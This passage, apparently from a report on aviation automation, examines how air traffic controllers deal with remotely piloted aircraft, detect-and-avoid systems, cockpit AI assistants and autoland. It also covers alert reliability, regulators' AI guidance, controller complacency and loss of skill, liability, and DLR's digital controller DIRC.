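When a remotely piloted aircraft loses its link, the FAA's order for controllers directs them to determine the aircraft's programmed procedure, coordinate with others so that the aircraft can fly it, and inform a supervisor. If the aircraft departs from that procedure, controllers are to treat it as an emergency.

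The programmed route can go out of date, like a route in an airliner's FMS. Suppose the controller turned Heron 6 left to avoid traffic a minute before the link failed. If the pilot had not updated the lost-link route, the aircraft may turn right again, towards that traffic. The pilot should therefore check the route after every significant clearance, but that takes time when the controller is changing the heading every minute.

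The software can also fail to follow the lost-link procedure. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from returning as programmed. It entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. Controllers can't guard against that kind of failure by clearing traffic only from the published lost-link route.

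### Detect-and-avoid

A pilot on board can look outside and avoid an aircraft that the controller has not mentioned. A remote pilot relies on a detect-and-avoid system, which combines transponder replies, broadcast positions and, on some aircraft, radar. Radar is needed to detect aircraft without a working transponder.

The system has to turn "keep well clear", which pilots judge by eye, into numbers. The American standard for larger uncrewed aircraft does this with three conditions. An aircraft is no longer well clear if the altitude difference is under 450 feet, the predicted horizontal miss is under 4,000 feet, and the following time is 35 seconds or less:

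*τ* = (*r*² − *D*²) / (*r* *c*)

Here *r* is the horizontal distance, *c* is the closing speed and *D* is 4,000 feet. The *D*² term makes the warning come earlier in slow encounters, and TCAS uses a minimum distance for the same reason. When two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude with a closing speed of 300 knots, the boundary is about 3.1 nautical miles.

The display gives the remote pilot an alert roughly a minute before that boundary and a more urgent one roughly half a minute before it. The pilot should agree a manoeuvre with the controller after the earlier alert, but after the urgent one should manoeuvre immediately and tell the controller as soon as possible. In the Dallas simulation, amber bands on the display marked the headings that would bring the aircraft too close to others.

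Agreeing on a turn takes most of the minute. Suppose the pilot takes 15 seconds to notice the alert and choose a heading, and 5 to request it. The controller thinks for 5 seconds and speaks for 5, and the pilot takes 7 to read back and enter the heading. Three of the one-way delays above bring the total to about 41 seconds. If other calls occupy the frequency for 20 seconds, the minute runs out and the pilot has to turn without a clearance.

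The system is most useful for avoiding aircraft the controller is not separating, such as a light aircraft flying under visual flight rules. But the remote pilot's turn to avoid one could lead towards an airliner that the controller is separating. The controller can see both aircraft and may offer a better heading if the pilot calls early enough.

If the aircraft still get too close, a collision avoidance system takes over. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger uncrewed aircraft, can command turns as well as climbs and descents, and can coordinate its commands with TCAS on an airliner. The aircraft can follow these commands automatically, which avoids the command delay and is essential if the link has failed. The FAA bars controllers from giving contrary instructions once a crew reports an advisory, but after a lost link the remote pilot may not know about the advisory, and until somebody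 reports it the controller may see only an unexplained turn.

### What is approved

As of late 2026, no airline appears to have permission to fly large passenger jets with one pilot, either throughout the flight or during long rest periods in the cruise. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet, and in other aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. They allow one pilot on some turboprops under certain conditions. An airline pilot may already nap at the controls, but European guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

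Remotely piloted flights have wider approval, mostly for military, government and small aircraft. The US military and border agency fly large drones in controlled airspace under specific FAA authorisations. In 2025 China licensed two companies to carry passengers on short flights in EHang's pilotless two-seat aircraft. Large remotely piloted cargo aircraft do not yet appear to have approval for routine flights among airliners. ICAO's first full standards for international remotely piloted flights under instrument rules are set to apply from November 2026, but national regulators still have to approve the operators.

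For small delivery drones, one remote pilot may supervise several aircraft. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) tested whether the number of drones, their bases or unexpected events affected the pilot's performance. Pilots used two monitors to supervise drones across a simulated area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas–Fort Worth. They had to watch the airspace, the weather and communications at the same time, and the simulation included scripted encounters with crewed aircraft. If one pilot supervised several larger aircraft, two controllers could call that pilot at the same moment about different aircraft, and one would have to wait.

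## What controllers need to know about reliability

Controllers can do little with a maker's claim that a radio assistant or a detect-and-avoid system is 99 percent reliable unless they know what the maker counted, and when and how the system fails the other 1 percent of the time.

### Why 99 percent can mean 9 percent

A warning system's miss rate is the share of dangerous situations in which it gives no alert, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which it gives one. Someone who has just received an alert needs a third figure, the share of alerts that are true, which depends on both rates and on how common dangerous situations are.

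Suppose that 1 encounter between aircraft in 1,000 is dangerous. A system catches 99 percent of the dangerous encounters and wrongly alerts in 1 percent of the safe ones. Over 100,000 encounters, the results are:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are true, or about 9 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of encounters that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangers the system catches and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

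*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every danger would raise the share of correct alerts to only 9.1 percent, because nearly all the wrong alerts come from safe encounters. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 50 percent. With the original system, the share would also be about 50 percent in airspace where 1 encounter in 100 is dangerous, but about 1 percent where only 1 in 10,000 is. A controller who moves to a quieter sector may therefore find the alerts less believable even though the equipment is the same.

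When the system is on board an aircraft, the controller learns of its alerts through requests to turn or through turns that nobody cleared. The controller would have to move other traffic for every such turn, and in this example about ten of every eleven would be unnecessary. These unnecessary turns are still no reason to ignore an alert, since the chance of danger is 9 percent when there is an alert, compared with 0.1 percent overall.

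The absence of an alert is much better evidence here, because only 1 of the 98,902 encounters without one is dangerous. But a system that is switched off also produces no alerts. At Überlingen, nobody had told the controllers that their visual conflict alert was unavailable, so they had no reason to watch more closely.

Overall accuracy is the least useful figure. The system in the table is right in 99 percent of encounters, but a system that never gave an alert would be right in 99.9 percent.

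### Six facts a controller can act on

Even the right percentages don't tell a controller what to do about a particular aircraft. These facts would help:

- **Which system is active.** A controller who knows that software is answering the radio can give one instruction at a time.
- **What it will do next.** If the controller knows the runway, there is time to clear it.
- **Whether it can take instructions.** If it can't, the controller has to move everyone else.
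- **The conditions in which it fails.** These are the occasions for a closer check.
- **How a failure looks from the ground.** The controller has only the radar picture and the radio, and needs to recognise the first sign of trouble on one of them.
- **Who can override it.** The controller may need to reach that person quickly.

Garmin's emergency autoland is certified, and Merlin Pilot is experimental. The table shows how much of this a controller would know about each system. For Merlin Pilot, it assumes the setup flown in Rhode Island, with a test pilot on board.

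| Fact | Emergency autoland | Merlin Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is active | A broadcast announces it | Synthetic voice, but no standard signal |
| What it will do next | Airport, runway and landing time | Whatever it reads back |
| Whether it can take instructions | No | Yes, if the pilot approves |
| The conditions in which it fails | Some known, such as a blocked runway | No published results by condition |
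| How a failure looks from the ground | Apparently not in the FAA's guidance | Perhaps a correct readback, then a wrong turn |
| Who can override it | A pilot on board, if there is one able to | The test pilot |

Autoland does well on the first three because its designers assumed that nobody in the cockpit would be able to explain what was happening, so they built the broadcast into the product. Certification alone would not have given controllers this information. TCAS is also certified, yet many controllers learn of its commands only when a pilot reports them.

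It is harder to say what a failing autoland would look like. An aircraft that turns away from the runway may only be circling to lose height, as the King Air did in Colorado. Two usable signs might be a time to landing that stops decreasing from one broadcast to the next and a broadcast that doesn't come when it is due. Most controllers will never see such an emergency, and those who do are unlikely to work this out at the time, so someone would need to tell them beforehand.

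A controller can at least test Merlin Pilot by giving it an instruction, but the result is hard to interpret. If the aircraft doesn't turn, the software may have processed the instruction incorrectly, the pilot may have withheld approval, or the autopilot may be in the wrong mode. The controller needs to reply differently in each case.

### Flight plans, transponder codes, notices and training

Controllers already receive some facts about an aircraft's equipment through the flight plan. The operator enters codes in one field of the international form to show what the aircraft carries and what its crew may use. The letter W, for example, means the aircraft is approved to fly with reduced vertical spacing. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, a controller can normally separate two approved aircraft by 1,000 feet, but must leave 2,000 feet above and below an aircraft without the approval. Other codes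 show which kinds of datalink the aircraft can use.

The letter W is useful because controllers can act on it directly. No standard letter appears to exist for an AI pilot assistant. If regulators created one, it would show that the aircraft carried the software but not whether the crew had switched it on. An operator could add a plain-language remark to the flight plan, though a busy controller may not have the remarks in view.

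Transponder codes show an aircraft's current status. Each code has four digits from 0 to 7, giving 4,096 combinations, a few of which have fixed meanings. Code 7500 means unlawful interference, 7600 radio failure and 7700 an emergency. Controllers can notice these codes quickly but learn little from them about the cause. An aircraft under autoland sends 7700, but so may one whose pilot is dealing with an engine fire and can answer questions. The American lost-link code, 7400, is closer to what controllers need for automated aircraft because it identifies the cause. No equivalent code seems to exist for software that is answering the radio or flying normally.

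Notices are for new or temporary information. The FAA issued one on autoland in 2020, for example, and later moved its contents into the standing order. Notices work well for a single system with stable behaviour, but if every update to every maker's assistant had one, controllers would soon have more than they could remember during a shift. For test flights, the operator can brief the local facility, but at least one controller in Alaska was unfamiliar with Merlin's flights.

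Controllers therefore have to learn in training how a system fails and what the failure looks like. That training starts from a weak position, since the 2013 working group found that air traffic personnel often knew too little about what aircraft can do. Without error figures from Merlin, an instructor could only tell controllers that the aircraft exists and may mishear them.

A workable arrangement would probably combine these channels. The flight plan could show that an aircraft carries an assistant and whether the assistant takes spoken instructions, and a transponder signal could show whether it is on. Training should cover the conditions in which the assistant fails, and controllers should get a notice when an update changes them.

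### Why learned software is harder to describe

Engineers who write conventional aircraft software break down what the aircraft has to do into smaller and smaller requirements, until each piece of code meets a specific one. If the software fails, they can trace the fault back through those requirements. Machine learning removes this link between requirements and code, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. A large neural network may consist of thousands of numerical weights used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can match a given weight to a requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing software standards to this shift from requirements-based to data-based development.

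The difference affects how mistakes can be corrected. The researchers who tested software on Icelandic calls could fix its trouble with the phrase "on conversion" by editing its hand-written rules. With a neural network, they would probably have had to add examples and retrain it, which might also have changed its response to other phrases.

Makers may be able to tell controllers less about when an AI system will fail than about when a conventional one will. Engineers can often work out the conditions in which a conventional system fails from its design. The FAA warns that the usual method of listing a system's possible failures and their effects may not work for AI, because engineers may be unable to identify its abnormal behaviour. In that case they have to rely on testing, which finds only the failures that occur in the tests. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning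 in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research done between 2021 and 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Learned software need not be unpredictable, however. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing as it operates. Engineers can test the version of a learned system that will fly, as they can with the fixed table in ACAS X. They can't do this with learning AI, because it may have changed since testing by the time a controller encounters it. The FAA treats learning AI as a subject for research and thinks it may need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

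Even fixed software changes when the maker updates it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radio assistant misunderstands 30 instructions in 1,000, all of them on noisy frequencies. Controllers learn to listen closely to its readbacks when there is noise. After an update it misunderstands only 20 in 1,000, but 10 of these are on clear frequencies. The maker has cut the errors by a third, but 10 errors now occur where controllers had learned to expect none. Both versions would also be in use for some time, with nothing to show which aircraft had which. Newer autoland software that can read runway closures has already created this problem on a small scale.

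### What the European and American regulators ask for

Europe is closer to binding rules on aviation AI. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act in aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

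Until then, developers work from an EASA concept paper. The latest final version, Issue 02 of March 2024, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, but EASA says in it that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03, which adds more advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August, and no final version appears to have followed. EASA has nevertheless applied earlier versions of the paper to individual certification projects through special conditions.

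The FAA's roadmap appears to still be at Version I. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, noted that both agencies planned to keep updating their roadmaps and that the FAA had set no dates for AI's arrival. The document sets out principles rather than requirements. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, since they already require manufacturers to show that equipment does its job and that any failure has acceptable effects. However, it considers the guidance on how to show this inadequate.

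In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for explanations with enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The detail should suit the situation, so the concept paper covers explanations for users separately from those for developers and for examination after the event. For example, a pilot choosing a diversion airport does not need a diagram of the network, but an accident investigator might.

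The FAA emphasizes that users should understand a system's modes, normal operation and malfunctions. It also advises against describing AI in human terms. In its roadmap, it says a pilot has to understand that the system is not "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". The same warning would suit controllers, who may be tempted to negotiate with an automated voice that reads back clearances correctly.

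For operating limits, EASA relies on a declared operational domain, the set of conditions in which the developer has evidence that the system works. Its suggested questions for regulators include where the boundaries lie and what the system should not be used for. The evidence should also cover abnormal conditions and unusual cases. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of Issue 03, reports that EASA treats the domain as a substitute for tracing each output to a requirement. The FAA similarly expects developers of learned AI to consider the whole range of conditions it will meet in service.

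For a radio assistant, the domain would have to include background noise, the languages on the frequency, and how controllers speak. The FAA discusses a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnicities than others and says its designer must show that it works for all pilots. By the same reasoning, a radio assistant should work for controllers with different accents.

A declared limit helps a controller only if the controller can tell when the aircraft has reached it. A controller could tell when an "English only" limit applies, but not when radio noise has passed a given level, because the noise that matters is at the aircraft's receiver, where the controller cannot hear it. The assistant would have to detect when noise exceeds the limit and ask for a repeat or hand the radio to the pilot.

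EASA suggests that regulators ask how the people responsible for monitoring a system will detect worsening performance, unexpected behaviour, and growing differences between its training data and current operating conditions. The FAA would make monitoring part of the safety programme that already follows each aircraft type through its service life. Developers may use flight data to train a better version, but they have to show that each new version is safe before using it, which limits how often they can release updates.

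These provisions would give regulators much of the information controllers need about failures, but would not by themselves get it to controllers. EASA recognises that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks whether that person's expected role is realistic when things go wrong. Regulators could ask the same about controllers whenever a safety case relies on them to notice a bad readback.

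### How controllers learn when to check a tool

The best evidence on how controllers learn a tool's weaknesses concerns software they use themselves. Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield have been studying British controllers for Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents to manage traffic. For their 2025 paper in *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield watched controllers at work in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and recorded discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

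Controllers trusted a tool more in some situations than in others. One described conflict-detection software that flagged many possible problems with a planned climb, at least half of which "were never conflicts". The skill was in picking out the real ones. Another controller estimated that a tool was "spot on" for 90 percent of what it did, but was cautious in situations where it had misled them before. Procter and Rouncefield call these regions of higher and lower trust "contours".

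The tools aren't named in those quotations, so the two figures may describe different software. Both could also be true of one tool. If it gave 20 alerts, half of them false, in 100 situations and correctly gave none in the other 80, it would be right 90 percent of the time.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers decide when to check a tool. They draw on unusual cases that they or a colleague have experienced, and on what they know about how the tool works. When in doubt, they compare it with another tool. They are also trained never to base a decision on a tool alone.

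Controllers learn much of what they know about reliability from colleagues. British controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and they discuss shortcuts and problems with one another. Different watches end up using the same equipment somewhat differently. Controllers are more formal with a newly qualified colleague, and spell out their intentions more, than with someone they know well. They still rely on the new colleague because they trust the training and assessment behind the qualification.

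These small studies of what people do and say provide convincing evidence of the methods controllers use, but much weaker evidence that the methods work. Nobody counted how often controllers dismissed a true alert, or checked one tool against another and still reached the wrong answer. It is also hard to know whether a predicted conflict would have happened if the controller changed the plan after seeing it.

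Procter and Rouncefield recommend designing AI agents to show controllers when to rely on them, so that controllers don't have to discover it all for themselves. They also want controllers to keep handling traffic, which British controllers already have to do for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified on a sector.

IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, writes in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) that its members need to understand why a system makes a recommendation but don't want lessons in programming it. The federation complains that controllers often join a project only when it reaches the simulator or final validation, too late to question whether anyone needs the tool. Its policy is that a controller's responsibility should shrink as automation increases and the ability to intervene declines. The policy concerns controllers'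 own systems, but it would be just as reasonable for an autoland aircraft that cannot follow their instructions.

Some controllers may not know that they are using AI. Cindy Hendrikse, who worked as an air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, studied this for a doctorate in aviation law at the University of Cape Town. She surveyed controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. She writes in allAfrica that participants did not trust AI to do their work, and that none of them knew how their own operations already used it.

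The article doesn't give the number of participants or list the AI in each workplace, so we can't tell from the result how widespread the ignorance is. Some respondents may have had little AI at work to know about. But the result suggests that controllers who say they distrust AI may be thinking of an imagined system rather than one they use.

Hendrikse's respondents also reported that training had not fully prepared them to use automated systems in practice, and most used workarounds to get past the systems' limits. Procter and Rouncefield treat workarounds as part of the skill that keeps traffic safe, while Hendrikse links them to incidents, including reduced separation between aircraft. Both accounts are plausible, since a workaround that suits one weakness of a tool can fail when the traffic or the software changes.

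### When the tool is in somebody else's cockpit

A controller gets much less practice with a cockpit assistant than with a desk tool, and so has less chance to learn its weaknesses. Suppose a controller handles 200 aircraft in a shift and gives each of them five instructions. If 1 aircraft in 500 has a radio assistant, the controller gives such software an average of two instructions per shift. At an error rate of 3 percent, it will misunderstand that controller about once in 17 shifts. If three makers share the market equally, the controller will encounter an error by any one maker's software about once in 50 shifts. Seeing ten of them, perhaps enough to notice a pattern, would take 500 shifts, or more than two years, and the maker may have updated the software several times by then.

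Controllers also can't see what words a cockpit assistant recognised or how uncertain it was. In the British operations rooms, controllers have the conflict-detection tools in front of them and can compare one display with another. They can still check a cockpit assistant to some extent, because radar shows whether the aircraft has turned and, in some places, the selected altitude is visible too. But this check usually comes after the software has acted.

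Controllers can work with pilots they have never met because they rely on the pilot's licence, much as they rely on a newly qualified colleague's training. A certificate could serve the same purpose for a software assistant. But controllers have also heard thousands of pilots make mistakes and know roughly what to expect, such as mixed-up digits or a hesitant voice. They have no such history with software, and what they learn from one maker's product may be wrong for the next.

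It is also somewhat unclear who the explanations are for. The European guidance refers to end users, such as a pilot with a cockpit assistant or a controller with a desk tool. A controller who talks to an assistant in an aircraft is not part of that aircraft's crew, but the software has to understand what the controller says. A designer who counts only the pilot as a user could put a clear explanation on the cockpit screen and give the controller none.

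The maker is in a much better position to learn about the assistant's errors. If 1,000 flights a day use the assistant and each receives 20 instructions, an error rate of 3 percent produces 600 misunderstandings daily. Software that recorded every correction from a controller could show within days whether the errors came from a noisy frequency, a local phrase or the latest update. It would miss errors that nobody corrected, but controllers could report some of those. No regulator appears to have proposed a regular way to send such findings to control rooms yet.

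## When controllers defer to automation

Controllers usually start deferring to software after it has been right for a long time. Suppose a conflict-detection aid misses 1 real conflict in 1,000, and a controller has five real conflicts per shift. The chance that the aid catches all 500 conflicts over 100 shifts is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so most controllers would work for months without seeing it miss one. When they search the radar for missed conflicts during that time, they find none, so they spend less time searching. The shorter searches have no visible effect while the aid is still finding the conflicts.

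If 300 such controllers work at a centre each day, their traffic includes 1,500 conflicts in total, and the aid misses one or two of them. The controller handling those aircraft has no particular reason to look for a missed conflict, because the screen looks the same as it does when there is no conflict.

High workload makes the problem worse, because controllers can easily drop a search that the aid already seems to be doing. They may also check less carefully when traffic is light. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* lists reduced alertness in quiet periods and poorer processing when workload suddenly rises as common lapses.

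### A conflict-detection aid that failed

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict-detection aid with experienced, fully qualified controllers in two simulations of free flight. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

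This kind of aid adds information to the controller's display, so the most likely explanation is that controllers searched less carefully when they had it. The comparison rests on a single conflict, which limits the precision of the estimated effect. But testing many failures in a row would have created a different problem, because controllers start checking again when the aid has just failed.

Such aids may still be worth keeping, because they can help controllers deal with more conflicts overall even if controllers find fewer of those the aids miss. In an invented example, controllers find 90 percent of conflicts unaided. With an aid, they respond to 99 percent of the conflicts it flags but find only 60 percent of those it misses. If the aid flags a share *q* of all conflicts, controllers deal with 0.99*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) of them, which exceeds 90 percent when *q* is above about 77 percent.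 The overall percentage would be misleading if the aid tended to miss the most dangerous conflicts.

### Faults that look like finished work

In a more recent experiment, the faulty software falsely indicated to controllers that it was dealing with a conflict. For *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 professional controllers at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, and analysed data from 17 of them. Each controller worked a busy simulated sector for 24 minutes, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at a time.

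For the first 8 minutes, the controllers had several new tools. A conflict solver slightly changed the speed of conflicting aircraft to move them further apart, and put a clock symbol beside each aircraft it was handling. A conflict-detection tool listed upcoming conflicts. Datalink replaced voice for 60 percent of the traffic. The researchers then removed the tools for 8 minutes and brought them back with faults for the last 8. The conflict solver now marked aircraft as managed without solving their conflicts, and the conflict-detection tool showed incoherent predictions.

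A false clock symbol is a harder test than a missing alert because it gives the controller a reason not to look. Similarly, a WILCO datalink reply or a correct readback from the cockpit indicates that someone is carrying out the clearance, even if the autopilot is in the wrong mode.

The experiment is less informative about how often controllers were fooled, because the performance score did not count unsolved conflicts. Every minute, controllers used a pop-up to rate their satisfaction with their handling of the traffic from 1 to 5. An expert observer rated each phase on the same scale. The researchers calculated the score by dividing the expert's rating by the controller's own, and then by the time the controller took to answer the pop-up. A controller with a 2 from the expert and a self-rating of 1 would therefore score twice as high as one with a 5 for both, if they answered equally fast.

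Borghini and colleagues focused mainly on brain activity. They used scalp electrodes to measure workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort, and found that scores were higher when these measures influenced one another more strongly. The faulty phase always came last, so fatigue and practice could also have affected controllers' performance in it.

Other researchers want to use such signals to keep controllers' attention from drifting. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain activity and eye movements, and adjusts the workstation's level of automation. The eye measurements would have to be better than the basic ones in the FAA's 1999 study, which barely showed when controllers were losing track of the traffic.

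Canadian controllers have a simpler method, which is to keep testing their technology. For *Views from the Ground* (2024), Lamoureux, Kramer and Dulude, who all work for NAV CANADA, the country's air traffic control company, observed and interviewed eight controllers in four of its units. These controllers handle far more aircraft than in the past and trust their technology very highly, but they still run the cursor over the list of system messages, clear alerts instead of letting them build up, confirm that automated functions have finished, and scan for aircraft at the wrong altitude for their direction.

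Controllers would discover a false clock symbol by confirming that the function has finished. They do this out of habit, so they don't have to suspect a fault first. Lamoureux and colleagues still warn that controllers can become overconfident. Their interviews were informal, and they didn't measure how many faults the routine catches.

### From the controller's desk to the cockpit

All these studies concern controllers' own tools. No published experiment appears to have measured whether controllers defer to automation on board an aircraft, so any conclusion about whether they do is an inference.

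Controllers probably also monitor automated aircraft less closely after long correct performance. A controller who has watched thousands of airliners level off at the right altitude has little reason to watch the next one closely. If radio assistants become common and rarely misread a clearance, controllers may listen less carefully to synthetic readbacks too. They currently hear too few of these readbacks to have developed such trust.

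Cockpit automation is harder for controllers to check because radar usually shows an error only after the aircraft has acted on it. Even a controller who is not deferring to the automation could therefore notice the error late.

Controllers are sometimes right to follow the aircraft's automation. A controller who stays silent while a crew follows a TCAS command is obeying the rules. With emergency autoland, the controller has to accept the announced runway but can still check that the aircraft is heading for it. A controller who cleared the runway and then stopped monitoring the aircraft would be deferring to the automation.

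### When each side relies on the other

Suppose a controller sends Northline 421 a new route by datalink. The crew loads it into the FMS and glances at it, expecting the controller's software to flag any mismatch. The controller sees WILCO and assumes both pilots have reviewed the route. Each side has a plausible reason to check less, but together they may miss an error that either would have caught without relying on the other.

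If two people check independently and each misses 10 percent of errors, 1 percent of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If each relaxes and misses 40 percent, 16 percent get past both. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 errors and adds an independent software check.

| | Errors missed by both people | Left after software that catches 95% | Left after software that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
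| Each misses 10% | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One misses 10%, the other 40% | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Each misses 40% | 160 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose two people independently check work that contains 1,000 errors. One careful checker would miss 100, and two would together miss 10. If adding software makes both people relax, they might together miss 160, more than one careful checker would miss alone. The software may still be worthwhile if it catches enough errors. If it catches 95 percent, 8 remain, fewer than the 10 that two careful people would miss without it. If it catches 90 percent, 16 remain, which is worse than having no software. The break-even point is about 94 percent.

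Those figures apply only to errors the software can detect. A warning that compares the selected altitude with the clearance can't detect a wrong turn in the FMS route. If the warning has made both people less careful in general, they will miss 160 of 1,000 route errors instead of 10.

It is also optimistic to assume that two checkers make mistakes independently. The two pilots who climbed early over the Pacific in 1999 had both misread the same message. If whatever misleads one checker always misleads the other, two people who each miss 40 percent of errors will still miss 40 percent when they work together.

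Nobody appears to have measured how much controllers and crews relax because of each other. Reliable data does seem to make crews relax, since the 2013 working group found them skipping FMS checks. A deliberate cross-check can also become a formality, as it did for the many crews who answered Gander's route check too soon.

Software can also remove the signs people use to tell who has checked what. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that automating some air traffic control tasks can disrupt the division of labour if designers ignore how people coordinate through shared objects. For example, a planner who sees a colleague's note beside two flights knows the colleague has considered them. If software resolves a conflict between the flights without leaving a mark, the planner may assume the colleague has checked the solution, when neither of them has.

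### Loss of skill

A controller who no longer checks automation closely may eventually be unable to take over from it. In the international survey that Cindy Hendrikse described in allAfrica, controllers reported complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills. They also said automation failures increased their workload. Hendrikse points out that by the time a failure happens, controllers may have lost the experience they need for procedural control, in which they separate aircraft by times and reported positions instead of radar.

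These are controllers' opinions, and nobody tested their skills. The effect of handing whole decisions to automation is even less certain. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), from Project Bluebird, states that no system in operation automates controllers' decision-making. This means nobody can have measured how well working controllers take over from such a system after years of supervising it.

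Procter and Rouncefield discuss two ways of using an AI agent. In one, the agent controls the sector and the controller steps in when necessary. In the other, the controller is in charge and the agent makes recommendations. They mention Britain's minimum of 14 hours' controlling a month and consider the first arrangement a risk to controllers' skills. They suggest rotating roles and training controllers in the agent's limits.

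Fourteen hours a month, or a little over three hours a week, protects a controller's skills only if the controller makes the decisions in that time. If an agent made 80 percent of them, and hours spent supervising it still counted, the controller would get the equivalent of less than three hours' practice a month. Even a full 14 hours of practice may not include a radar failure or any other rare event in which those skills matter most.

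IFATCA, the controllers' federation, wants a refresher course at least once a year. If a controller's skills have declined because of a new tool and the employer hasn't provided the training to maintain them, the federation says traffic should be reduced to match those skills when the tool fails. This is sensible, but reducing traffic at that point doesn't remove the aircraft already in the sector, so an employer would have to reduce it beforehand or have another controller ready.

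Some loss of skill may be acceptable. The federation compares AI with the arrival of radar and accepts that some skills may stop being important, but finds it very hard to say which ones. The experienced Canadian controllers thought new colleagues should still learn to scan the display systematically. If datalink replaces most voice clearances, catching a wrong number in a readback could become a skill that controllers rarely practise but occasionally need.

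### Responsibility for following the machine

In its 2025 paper, IFATCA asks what liability controllers will have when they are advised, or even compelled, to follow a machine's orders. The federation's policy is that responsibility should shrink with the ability to intervene, so controllers who have no choice should bear less of it. Liability is harder to determine when they can refuse.

Under another of the federation's policies, a controller is not responsible if an automated system's resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation. But the federation assumes that a controller who ignored optional advice would almost certainly be held liable if aircraft then lost separation, even if the controller had been sure the advice was wrong.

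Blaming controllers for rejecting good advice but not for following bad advice would encourage them to defer to the software. Suppose a controller thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a proposed heading is wrong. Rejecting it would be better for the aircraft, but the controller would risk blame in the 40 percent of cases where the software was right, and following it would carry no blame. If controllers were instead liable for all the bad advice they followed, they would have to recheck everything and the tool would save no time.

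It would be fairer to judge controllers by what they could have known at that moment and whether they had time to check. Controllers often have good reasons for rejecting advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives examples of software that solves one conflict but introduces another, or lacks information the controller has. But controllers may struggle to prove afterwards that their reasons were good. Systems that follow EASA's guidance could make this harder, since IFATCA notes that the guidance calls for AI that can detect a user's poor decisions in time-critical situations and alert the user. A record of such an alert could count against a controller who was right to ignore it.

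The federation represents controllers, and its policies don't bind courts. It acknowledges that each state's legal system decides who is responsible. Its paper also considers whether liability could be based on a defect in the product rather than the controller's negligence, which would make the manufacturer or the organisation that introduced the product liable. Until this is settled, the federation wants controllers to be free not to use an AI tool.

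According to IFATCA, existing law is also poorly suited to arrangements that pass responsibility between controllers, pilots and technical systems during a flight, as self-separation would routinely do. Responsibility would be similarly hard to assign if a radio assistant misinterpreted a clearance and the controller missed the mistake in the readback, because the pilot in command, the controller and the manufacturer would each have had some part in the error. Hendrikse also asks who is responsible when controllers need workarounds to use their systems at all.

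### The German digital controller

The main argument for relying more on automation is that the same number of controllers could handle more flights. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed a digital controller called DIRC that can take on some tasks and coordinate with a human controller on who does what. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that, in simulations, human and digital controllers together managed up to 25 percent more traffic than the current maximum for a sector.

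DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* says European controllers in the exercises handled the extra traffic "safely and efficiently". The two announcements don't give the number of controllers, the length of the runs, the number of losses of separation, or how often DIRC made a mistake. No full study with those results appears to be public. The 25 percent figure is therefore hard to interpret, and "up to" means it was the best result rather than the average.

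Controllers have also exceeded sector limits in simulations without a digital colleague, so exceeding them with one is less remarkable. In NASA's 2004 experiment, controllers with better conflict tools handled peaks 17 to 44 percent above the usual limit in three sectors, though the two laboratories may have measured capacity differently. A fairer test of DIRC would give the same traffic to two human controllers with equally good tools. Researchers have used this kind of design to compare controllers working alone with pairs at two traffic levels.

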